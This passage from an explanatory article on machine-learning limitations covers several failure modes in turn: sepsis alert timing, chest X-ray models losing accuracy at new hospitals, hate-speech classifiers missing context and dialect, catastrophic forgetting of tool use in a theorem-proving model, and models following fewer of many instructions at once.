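The recorded onset can also come late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The revised model's typical warning came about two hours before onset at Tufts, 3.4 hours at Mass General Brigham, and between 1.9 and 10.3 hours in the other four systems. Seven hours may be optimistic, because a case description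 is easier to judge than a patient on a busy ward. Even so, many alerts that count as early in these studies would come after a well-informed doctor would have wanted to start treatment.

### A tool with better results

Accuracy alone does not show whether patients benefit. The best-known favourable evidence is for another tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters at several sites, in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The review attributes much of this success to hospitals building the alerts into clinical routine, with a set response to each one. TREWS also seems to be more accurate than Epic's model, which may have contributed. Response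 times depended on clinicians and were not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

Evidence from another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, supports the idea that the response matters. This score estimates the risk of general decline, not sepsis in particular. One hospital had a nurse and a doctor confer whenever a patient's score crossed the threshold. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, reports that escalations in care were 10.4 percentage points less frequent among patients just above the threshold than among those just below it, who should have been about equally ill. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, sending the same score's alerts directly to rapid response teams reduced mortality by 18%, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly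 to Rapid Response Teams*.

The 2026 review also describes a trial of alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, which hospital sites switched on in random order. About 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not staff could see the alerts, and antibiotics came no sooner. For Epic's sepsis model, Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes. It found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began, but it identified cases from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if treatment had not improved.

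### Chest X-rays from another institution

Models that read X-rays can also lose accuracy when the images come from a new hospital. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 518 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital and 488 from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The models were NV-Reason, from the chip company Nvidia, and ChexReason, which the researchers made by fine-tuning a general medical model from Google.

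They scored each finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, by its F1. This is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the positive predictive value and R is the sensitivity. The overall score is the plain average across findings, so rare findings count as much as common ones. NV-Reason's score fell by 61%, from 0.755 on the Stanford images to 0.297 on the NIH images. ChexReason's fell by 30%, from 0.346 to 0.243.

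However, the Stanford average covered 14 categories of findings and the NIH average only nine, leaving out some that ChexReason scored well on, such as tubes and other medical devices. On the nine shared categories, the published scores fell by 57% for NV-Reason but only 11% for ChexReason. The institutions also labelled their images differently, so a model could lose points on the NIH test by following Stanford's conventions. ChexReason's training images followed the same labelling scheme as Stanford's but came from neither institution, so moving to a new hospital did not by itself ruin its score.

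A comparison on the same NIH images avoids these problems. ChexReason first learned to imitate written explanations of X-rays, then received rewards for matching the labels in its training data. The second stage raised its score on the Stanford images by 23% but lowered it on the NIH images by 19%, from 0.299 to 0.243. Berger and colleagues conclude that the rewards taught it the labelling scheme more than the signs of disease.

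A model can also use the hospital itself as a shortcut. Berger and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Compton and others showing that X-ray models often rely on traces in an image that reveal which hospital it came from. Suppose that 30% of the training images from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 5% of those from another. A network that detects the hospital can then improve its predictions without using the appearance of the lungs, but this doesn't help at a third hospital. A network trained on images from only one of the two hospitals could not use this difference, so adding a second hospital's data can make a model less accurate elsewhere.

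## Hate-speech classifiers and the meaning of a post

A hate-speech classifier estimates the probability that a post attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Platforms use the estimate to decide which posts to remove or send to human reviewers. The same sentence can be an insult from one person and a joke from another, but classifiers usually receive only the sentence.

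### From words to a score

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) used logistic regression, the method used in the first Epic sepsis model. The inputs are words and short phrases, and the function σ again converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose that "deserves to die" has a weight of 4, "no" has a weight of −0.3, the other words have no weight, and the constant term is −2. A post that contains only the threatening phrase scores σ(2.0), or 0.88. "No immigrant deserves to die" scores σ(1.7), or 0.85. A platform that removes every post scoring above 0.5 would remove both. The platform could choose a different threshold, but that would not help much because the two scores are so close.

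Newer classifiers use language models such as Google's BERT, which process each word together with the words around it. They can in principle learn how "no" changes the meaning of a sentence, but training may not require it. If nearly every training post with "deserves to die" is hateful, the phrase alone predicts the label well, and the network can rely on it. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar, earlier finding about Perspective, a widely used Google tool that scores the toxicity of comments. It gave high scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man" because "gay" was often an insult in its training data.

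### One sentence in four settings

People could post the sentence "The queers have taken over the high street" for different reasons. A hostile stranger might post it under a photograph of a Pride march. A newspaper might quote it in a report about the councillor who wrote it. Another user might repeat it in a reply to the councillor and add, "What a shameful thing to write." A gay man might post it for his friends with a picture of them outside a café.

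The newspaper's quotation marks and the reply's last sentence are in the text, so a classifier could use them. If the reply were only "Shameful", the classifier would also need the councillor's post. Sometimes the context it needs is in another medium. A Turkish Instagram user posted part of an interview in which the musician Ye praised Hitler, together with a video of a reporter condemning him. According to The Forward's *Meta’s Oversight Board urges improved distinction between hate speech and criticism*, Meta removed the post and restored it only after its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, took up the case.

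The stranger's post and the friend's post may have exactly the same words. To tell them apart, a system needs to know how the writer relates to the group, who the readers are, and perhaps what they said to each other earlier. If x is the text and c the setting, the best score available from the text alone is

P(hateful | x) = Σ P(hateful | x, c) · P(c | x)

where the sum runs over all the settings in which people write those words. If 70% of such posts are hostile, the best score is 0.7 for every one of them. A threshold of 0.5 removes the friend's post along with the abuse, and a threshold of 0.8 leaves all the abuse up. As with the customer who orders "a coke", more examples of the same words would not help.

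Platforms have some of the missing information. The prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) has a field for account information next to the post. But a platform seldom knows whether a writer is gay or Black, and people can lie about it. The Oversight Board found users who seemed to be Black applying the monkey emoji to themselves, but it could not verify who they were (*Emojis Targeting Black People*, 2026).

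### What HateCheck found in 2020

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which of these settings a classifier gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short cases divided into 29 tests, each for one kind of statement. They chose the kinds by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, and eleven contain harmless ones that closely resemble them, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

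They tested four systems on it: two BERT models, Perspective, and the commercial product SiftNinja. The table shows the share of cases each system classified correctly.

| Type of statement | Correct label | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
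| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Swearing without hate | Not hateful | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Perspective flagged nearly all the explicit hatred, but also 96% of the sentences that rejected it. SiftNinja did well on negation and quotation mainly because it flagged so little, missing 92% of the explicit hatred. Yet it flagged 81.5% of the reclaimed slurs, a larger share than of the hateful slurs. This suggests that SiftNinja was reacting to particular terms, though the comparison is rough because the two slur tests may not use the same words.

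All four systems are now old. Röttger and colleagues included only cases that can be judged from the sentence alone, so the systems had the context they needed when they failed on negation and quotation. The friend's post about the high street would be harder because its meaning depends on information outside the sentence.

### Dialect as a false signal

Some classifiers also give harmless posts high toxicity scores because of the dialect they are written in. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave 95% to the equivalent "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless.

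The researchers trained a classifier on each of two large collections of labelled tweets and measured how often each wrongly flagged a tweet. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. The first classifier's overall accuracy was still higher on the tweets in African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Most of those tweets presumably carried the offensive label, so errors on the few harmless ones had little effect on its accuracy.

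These error rates are accurate only if the labels are correct, which is doubtful. Sap and colleagues asked paid annotators, three quarters of whom described themselves as white, whether tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when annotators saw only the text, 33.1% when they were also told the dialect, and 30.1% when they were asked to consider the writer's likely race. A classifier trained on the first set of answers also learns the effects of the annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect.

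Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections and found a similar gap. One classifier labelled 17% of tweets by likely Black users and 6.5% of those by likely white users as offensive. It labelled about 5% and 2% as hate speech. These are shares of all tweets, so the gap could partly reflect real differences in how often the two groups swear. When the researchers compared only tweets containing the same slur or swear word, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

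The problem persists in software people still use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a popular free model. It scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate".

### Moderators that read the rules

A conventional classifier learns its rule from labels, so a platform that changes the rule needs new labels. Newer systems take the rule as written text. In the 2025 study of reinforcement learning, the input joins an instruction, a policy and a post. The language model estimates the probability that the post violates the policy, and the platform then applies a threshold as before.

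The right answer also depends on the rule. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two policies for the same moderator. One allows slurs used without dehumanising intent, and the other removes any slur "regardless of intent". The friend's post about the high street may stay up under the first policy but must come down under the second, however well the system understands it.

Policy-reading models do well on general tests. *CoPE* (2025) presents a small model that reached an F1 of 91% on its developers' own hate-speech test, where OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o reached 87%. (F1 is the measure used earlier for the chest X-ray models.) On an outside benchmark, both scored 84%. CoPE's higher F1 on its developers' test came with more false flags. In a sample with 1,000 hateful posts, the published rates imply that CoPE would catch 930 and wrongly flag about 115 other posts, while GPT-4o would catch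 780 and wrongly flag about 24. A platform worried about silencing people might prefer GPT-4o.

In October 2025, OpenAI released its own model for classifying content under a written policy, described in the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). On two tests of harmful content, the larger version scored 82.9% and 79.3%, about 2.5 points above the general-purpose model it was built from. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. A specialised classifier can therefore still be the better choice when a company can afford the labels and its rule doesn't change.

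*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) isolates posts whose meaning depends on context, which none of those scores do. It uses 300 posts containing a racial, anti-gay or sexist slur. At least five people from the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers tested four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective, which Google is retiring.

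A system that labelled every use "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The systems did worst on the racial slur. Those built for moderation were not consistently better or worse than the others. The worst system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers had designed it to check requests to chatbots.

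Adding definitions to the prompt helped four systems and made two worse. For ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, F1 on reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64 once its policy stated that reclaimed language was allowed. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the system became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that it did improve slightly at this, but the lower estimates for derogatory uses make real abuse easier to miss.

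The test was also partly unfair to the systems. Annotators answered as if the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt gave the language models only a definition of the task. The systems' low scores may therefore reflect missing information as well as poor reading. The general-purpose models were GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones may do better.

Another possible remedy is a more detailed rulebook. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) used the much newer Gemini 4 Argon to develop one from labelled posts, with explicit guidance on self-reference and on replies that condemn bigotry. On posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal, it reached an average F1 of 68.35% across the three labels. In a comparison of subgroups, its false-positive rate for hate speech was 16.79%.

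### A Kenyan comment and a monkey emoji

In February 2025 a Facebook user in Kenya dismissed a politician's statement as meant for "tugeges", a mocking word for his supporters. Meta had added the word to its slur list a year earlier, defining it as an insult to the Kikuyu, the country's largest ethnic group. An automated system was searching for listed slurs because of political tension before the 2027 elections. It removed the comment, and Meta penalised the account. The user appealed, but a human moderator upheld the removal.

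The Oversight Board found that the comment had broken no rule (Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*). The word might have qualified as a slur during the 2022 elections, but many Kenyans had since begun using it for anyone who follows a politician blindly, an example of concept shift. The software correctly matched a word on the list, and the moderator applied the same list, so neither could catch the mistake. Meta took the word off the list after the Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after its removal.

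Coded language can also cause classifiers to miss hate speech. In May 2025 users in Brazil and Ireland posted monkey emojis to demean Black people. Meta's classifier labelled the Brazilian post acceptable. It took no action on the Irish one because it could not confidently identify the language, which was English. Human reviewers also left both posts up, partly because Meta had sent the Portuguese post to someone who didn't know Portuguese. Adding the emoji to a list of banned terms would not solve the problem, since most of the popular posts that use it show monkeys or harmless pranks.

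Meta now uses large language models to recheck posts, mostly those already flagged for removal. This could keep comments like the Kenyan one from being removed, but it would not find racist posts that the first classifier had allowed. In March 2026 the company said it would rely more on advanced AI and less on outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

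It is hard to judge how well any of this works in less-studied languages. In June 2026 the Board published five cases in which Meta had wrongly removed slurs used in a friendly or self-referential way, and four of them were not in English (Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026)). Five selected appeals can't establish an error rate, and they don't show whether software or people made the first decision. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to publish accuracy figures that can be compared across languages, but Meta had not done so by June 2026. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a research test, covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

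There is even less evidence on irony. Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because people disagreed about which jokes are hateful, a question that one campaigner they interviewed called "a value judgment thing".

### When people disagree too

If people can't agree on what is hateful, it may seem unreasonable to blame a classifier for disagreeing with them. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa,

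κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is how often two judges agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, with a kappa of 0.48. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. On whether the tweet offended the annotators themselves, kappa was only 0.30.

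The systems that Chance and Chang tested had kappas between −0.10 and 0.30 against the community's majority judgment. These values aren't directly comparable with the lower human figure, though they look close to it, because the posts and questions were different. A fair comparison would measure how well each annotator agrees with the others on the same 300 posts.

The objection has some force for tweets like those, but not for HateCheck. Its annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.93) even before the researchers removed the few unclear cases, so a classifier that flags "No [group] deserves to die" as hateful is wrong by almost anyone's standard.

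Human disagreement is partly systematic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Averaging the ratings of more annotators of the same kind would not remove this bias. Moderators can also agree and be wrong. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* describes an earlier case about Arabic-speaking LGBT users, in which three moderators all wrongly judged that a post with reclaimed words broke the rules.

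Many disputed posts become clear once people see more of the context. In January 2025 an Instagram user in Argentina published a protest poem as a series of eight images. An automated system flagged the second image, which contained two slurs, and sent only that image to a moderator, who removed it. A second reviewer agreed. Meta's policy experts later read all eight images and restored it because the poem as a whole defended the people the slurs usually target (Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*). The remedy here is to show the whole series to whoever decides, whether a person or a model.

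More context would not have settled the argument over "tugeges", because both sides already knew the language and the politics. Kenya's official commission on ethnic relations warned in June 2024 that the word "demeans and dehumanizes people", though it did not add the word to its list of hate speech. A national coalition on free expression regarded the comment as political speech that Meta should have protected. A platform has to choose a rule for such a post and defend it, and passing the case to a person only changes who applies the rule. Training on the majority label hides that choice, because a three-to-two split among annotators is recorded as "hateful", just as a unanimous vote would be. The collection that Chance and Chang used keeps every annotator's answer, so a developer could instead train a system to predict how much people will disagree.

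## A theorem-proving model that lost its other skills

Fine-tuning made OpenAI's moderation model slightly better at its job, but it can also remove skills a model already had. Goedel-Prover-V2, a language model that writes mathematical proofs, is an extreme case. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, which made it much better at proofs. But Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* that the fine-tuned model could hardly call tools, something Qwen3-32B does well.

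### Proofs and tool calls

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from its rules or from something already proved. A library called Mathlib holds many thousands of proved theorems, but a proof that uses one must refer to it by its exact name. Wilson's theorem, a classic result about prime numbers, appears there as FiniteField.prod_univ_units_id_eq_neg_one. A model that can't produce such a name from memory could look it up with a search tool.

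A language model only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. If a user asks for the temperature in Oslo and the prompt describes a function named get_weather, the model should write that name with "Oslo" as the argument. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tests this skill with functions for weather, databases, file systems and other purposes. In some of its questions, none of the available functions help, so the model should make no call.

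Chung and colleagues tested Goedel-Prover after its fine-tuning and again after a later stage of reinforcement learning, which also used only Lean problems. They then tried to repair both versions. ProofNet has 186 problems to prove in Lean, and MiniF2F has 244. A problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Correct function calls | Correctly made no call | ProofNet solved | MiniF2F solved |
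|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 80.0% | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| Goedel-Prover, fine-tuned | 4.6% | 95.8% | 21.5% | 84.0% |
| Fine-tuned, plus 100 repair examples | 83.8% | 21.7% | 25.8% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuned, plus 18,000 repair examples | 80.2% | 49.2% | 28.0% | 85.3% |
| Goedel-Prover, after reinforcement learning | 18.1% | 91.3% | 22.6% | 87.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, plus 100 repair examples | 85.8% | 21.7% | 26.9% | 83.2% |

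The function-call figures cover the part of the benchmark known as "non-live". Results on the "live" part follow the same pattern.

### A repair with 100 examples

To repair Goedel-Prover, Chung and colleagues needed examples in which a model searches Mathlib and then writes a correct proof. Goedel-Prover wrote good proofs but didn't search. Qwen3-32B could search, but Lean accepted fewer than 0.5% of its proofs. The researchers therefore kept Qwen3-32B's searches and had Goedel-Prover write the proofs, which raised the acceptance rate to 21%. They then trained Goedel-Prover on 100 of the best results for 128 passes.

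This brought function calling almost back to its old level. It also improved the model's theorem proving on ProofNet, where the fine-tuned version now solved 48 problems instead of 40. Of those 48 proofs, 45 used a theorem that the search had found, and 36 used at least one theorem that had never appeared in the model's ProofNet answers without the tool. On MiniF2F, the fine-tuned version solved slightly fewer problems, 200 instead of 205.

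The repair did not restore the model's ability to tell when a tool is unnecessary. Before the repair, the model scored 95.8% on questions that needed no tool, but only because it hardly ever called one. Afterwards it scored 21.7%, far below Qwen3-32B's 80.0%. Every repair example contained a search, so the model had no examples of when not to use a tool. Such needless calls could do harm if they were commands to a file system rather than searches, which only waste time.

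### Why new training damages old skills

Researchers observed catastrophic forgetting long before today's language models. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 4, until it got them all right, and then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned new adjectives to go with a list of nonsense syllables, and they lost the old pairings over time rather than all at once.

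The model lost its other skills because it uses the same weights, the adjustable numbers in a network, for every task. Shared weights let a network apply what it learned from one example to another, but a change that helps with a new task can also alter the answers to an old one.

A network with a single weight w is enough to show this. Suppose that its loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on task A ends at w = 1, with a loss of 0. Training on task B then moves w in small steps that reduce (w + 1)², and nothing in the calculation refers to task A. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is

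w ← w − 0.1 · 2(w + 1)

The first step takes w from 1 to 0.6 and raises the loss on task A from 0 to 0.16. After ten steps, w is about −0.79 and the loss on task A is about 3.2. Training settles at w = −1, where the loss is 0 on task B and 4 on task A.

Training on both tasks together minimises the sum

(w − 1)² + (w + 1)² = 2w² + 2

which is lowest at w = 0 and leaves a loss of 1 on each task. This is a better compromise, but the network has learned neither task fully, because one weight can't be both 1 and −1.

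A second weight, v, that affects only task B can remove the conflict. The losses are then (w − 1)² for task A and (w + v + 1)² for task B, and both are zero when w = 1 and v = −2. But ordinary training on task B, starting from w = 1 and v = 0, lowers both weights equally, because both have the same effect on task B, and stops at w = 0 and v = −1. The loss on task B is then zero, but the loss on task A has risen to 1, even though the network could have done both tasks. Goedel-Prover was evidently capable of both its tasks too, since the repaired version could write proofs and call tools.

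### Erased or suppressed

Chung and colleagues argue that fine-tuning suppressed the tool-calling skill without erasing it. If the skill had been erased, they would expect recovery to grow steadily with the number of examples and not to extend to other tools. Instead, 100 examples worked about as well as 18,000, and practice at searching Mathlib restored calls to unrelated functions. Their table also shows that reinforcement learning on Lean problems alone had already raised the function-calling score from 4.6% to 18.1%, which suggests that the skill was still there.

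The quick recovery is less conclusive than it looks. Goedel-Prover went through 100 examples 128 times, for a total of 12,800 presentations. The searches in those examples came from Qwen3-32B, so they showed Goedel-Prover how its own base model calls tools. The paper describes the format of these calls as different from the benchmark's, which uses a notation called JSON, but the prompt printed in the paper also specifies JSON, placed between two tags. The study also didn't include a similar model that never had the skill for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the recovery was ordinary learning.

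Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, made such a comparison with sums. After their network had forgotten the ones, they retrained it on the ones together with the threes, which were new to it. The ones went from 12.5% to 86.3% correct in three rounds, but this was not evidence of surviving knowledge, because the network did about equally well on the threes over the first five rounds. The ones came out clearly ahead only over 25 rounds, which showed that some knowledge had survived. French adds that later studies found forgetting that relearning did not quickly reverse.

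Suppression still seems the better explanation for the model's lost ability to call tools, mainly because the recovery extended to functions absent from the repair examples. The results can't show what happened to its judgement about when not to call one. The original fine-tuning may have damaged that judgement, or the one-sided repair may have taught the model to call a tool every time.

### Ways to keep old skills

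Developers can try to prevent forgetting with replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that a language model did not forget its original training data when that data made up as little as 1% of the mixture. That much replay would hardly help the one-weight network, which would settle at w = −0.98. With two weights, however, even a 1% share of task A makes w = 1 and v = −2 the only solution with zero loss. Spare capacity may be why large models need so little replay. But a developer who starts from someone else's model may not have its original data, and a small random sample may contain few examples of a rare skill.

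Another approach is to penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017. Training then minimises

L(θ) + λ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is a weight and θᵢ* is its value before the new training. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, task A depends on w but not on v, so w stays at 1 and v moves to −2. The difficulty is in estimating Fᵢ for a general-purpose model, which has more old tasks than anyone could list.

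Chung and colleagues did not test such a penalty on Goedel-Prover, but they did try a cruder way of staying close to the old weights. They blended Goedel-Prover's weights with Qwen3-32B's in different proportions. As Qwen3-32B's share rose, the model regained its ability to call tools but its proof scores fell, and no blend kept both skills at full strength. Blending treats all weights alike, so a penalty that singled out the important ones might have worked better.

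An adapter is a small addition to a model that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. A common design replaces a large table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin side of B and A is 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but an active adapter can still interfere with old skills, so the system needs a way to determine when to use it. In the example, v does no harm only because it is switched off for task A.

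The image detectors described earlier provide recent evidence for leaving the original weights unchanged. Perception Encoder became much less accurate on unfamiliar images when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, though that test did not measure whether the model kept its older skills.

### Web agents and an unfamiliar prompt

Fine-tuning can also tie a skill to the format used in training. In *RiskWebWorld*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models that operate a web browser 1,513 tasks from e-commerce risk management, such as checking a merchant's registration or tracking a shipment. For each task, the model had at most 20 steps. At each step it received a screenshot and the page's structure, and replied with an action such as a click.

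The best general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Pro, completed 49.1% of the tasks. Four of the five models specialised in operating screens completed between 0% and 1.4%. The small specialised models that the researchers examined often identified a sensible next step but wrote an invalid command, and three failed actions in a row ended the attempt. Their low scores may therefore reflect trouble with the command format as much as with browsing. Three of the four low-scoring models were much smaller than the leading general models, though the fourth had 72 billion weights and still scored zero.

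BU-30B was the exception, completing 32.4%. Its developers had fine-tuned the general model Qwen3-VL-30B on data from Browser Use, a browser-control program. The test also used Browser Use's prompt, so Chen and colleagues replaced it with a shorter one to see whether BU-30B depended on it.

| Model | Type | Detailed prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General | 47.1% | 46.0% |
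| Kimi-K2.5 | General | 32.6% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | General | 24.2% | 21.8% |
| BU-30B | Specialised | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Specialised | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| ShowUI-2B | Specialised | 0.0% | 0.0% |

BU-30B scored 8 points higher than the model it was built from with the familiar prompt, but 6 points lower with the short one. Chen and colleagues conclude that specialised models are more sensitive to the prompt, but the evidence comes almost entirely from BU-30B. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's decline amounts to about three tasks, and ShowUI-2B's score had no room to fall.

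Specialisation does not always have this effect. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in the test's browser environment. Its success rate rose from 20.2% to 36.4% with the detailed prompt and from 17.5% to 32.3% with the short one.

### Many instructions at once

A model that has kept all its skills may still fail to use several of them in the same answer. This limit also affects general-purpose models, including those that developers turn into specialised products. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between 1 and 12 instructions for a single text. A prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. A program checked each instruction separately. The table shows the average share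 of instructions that three of the models followed.

| Number of instructions | GPT-5.5 | Claude 4.7 Opus | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 78.9% | 62.4% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 83.3% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 83.5% | 52.3% |
| 6 | 85.8% | 78.0% | 47.3% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 66.3% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| 12 | 53.0% | 37.2% | 37.3% |

The chance of following every instruction falls much faster. When given eight instructions, the 15 models followed each one about 41% of the time on average, but followed all eight 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but even its rate of fully correct answers fell below 50% at seven instructions. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below 50% at three or fewer.

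Much of this follows from multiplying probabilities. If a model follows each of k instructions with probability p, and the failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability pᵏ. A model that follows each instruction 95% of the time would therefore follow all 12 only 54% of the time. Vasileva found that failures within an answer were nearly independent, but GPT-5.5's failures seem to cluster more. Given six instructions, it followed 85.8% of them. If its failures were independent, about 40% of its answers would be fully correct, but at least 50% were. Refusals are one possible reason, since a refusal can break many instructions at once.

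Some of the decline also comes from the limit on output length. When Vasileva let Claude 4.7 Opus write up to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 4,096, the model rose from tenth place to second. Asking models to plan first did not help. Letting them correct their answer, or taking the best of five attempts, typically helped them handle one or two more instructions.

The kind of instruction matters at least as much as the number. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. With the full list of 500, the best model included 68%. The software company Arize repeated the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026), and newer models included all 500. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from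 one dip. Yet in Vasileva's test the same model followed barely half of 12 mixed instructions. A model meets the requirement to include a word as soon as it writes that word, but it has to keep to a limit on sentence length or total word count until the end of the text.

Instructions can also interfere with the main task. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Mittal in which requiring answers in a particular form reduced one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

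Dividing the work may help. In *LIFT* (2026), Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues had models write documents with up to 80 instructions, each applying to one section. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 out of 1 on average. When far fewer instructions applied to the whole document, it scored 0.71, and none of the 17 models scored above 0.85. Capacity alone can't explain the difference, because the much weaker GPT-5 nano also scored 0.71 on the whole-document tasks. Another language model graded whether some of the instructions were followed, and it agreed only moderately well with human graders. Still, someone who needs a long report from such a model has reason to attach each requirement to the section it concerns, and to check separately any that apply throughout.

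## One network trained for many robot tasks

Goedel-Prover lost its tool-calling skill because its developers trained it on proofs after it had learned everything else. Developers can instead train a network on all its tasks together, so that no task drops out of the training data. This guards against catastrophic forgetting, but the tasks still share the same weights, and the network may learn each task less well than if it had trained on that task alone. This trade-off matters most for robots, because a useful household robot needs hundreds of skills, and demonstrations are expensive to collect.

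AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, avoided the problem by using a separate network for each game. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) used one method to train all three networks, and each beat a leading program in its game. But the chess network can't play Go. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, describes the history of game programs as a move from narrow AI towards "somewhat more general intelligence". AlphaZero's method was general, but each trained network was as narrow as KataGo's. The networks even used different formats, with the Go network choosing among 362 possible moves on a 19-by-19 board and the chess network among 4,672 encoded moves on an 8-by-8 board.

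### Gato's 604 tasks

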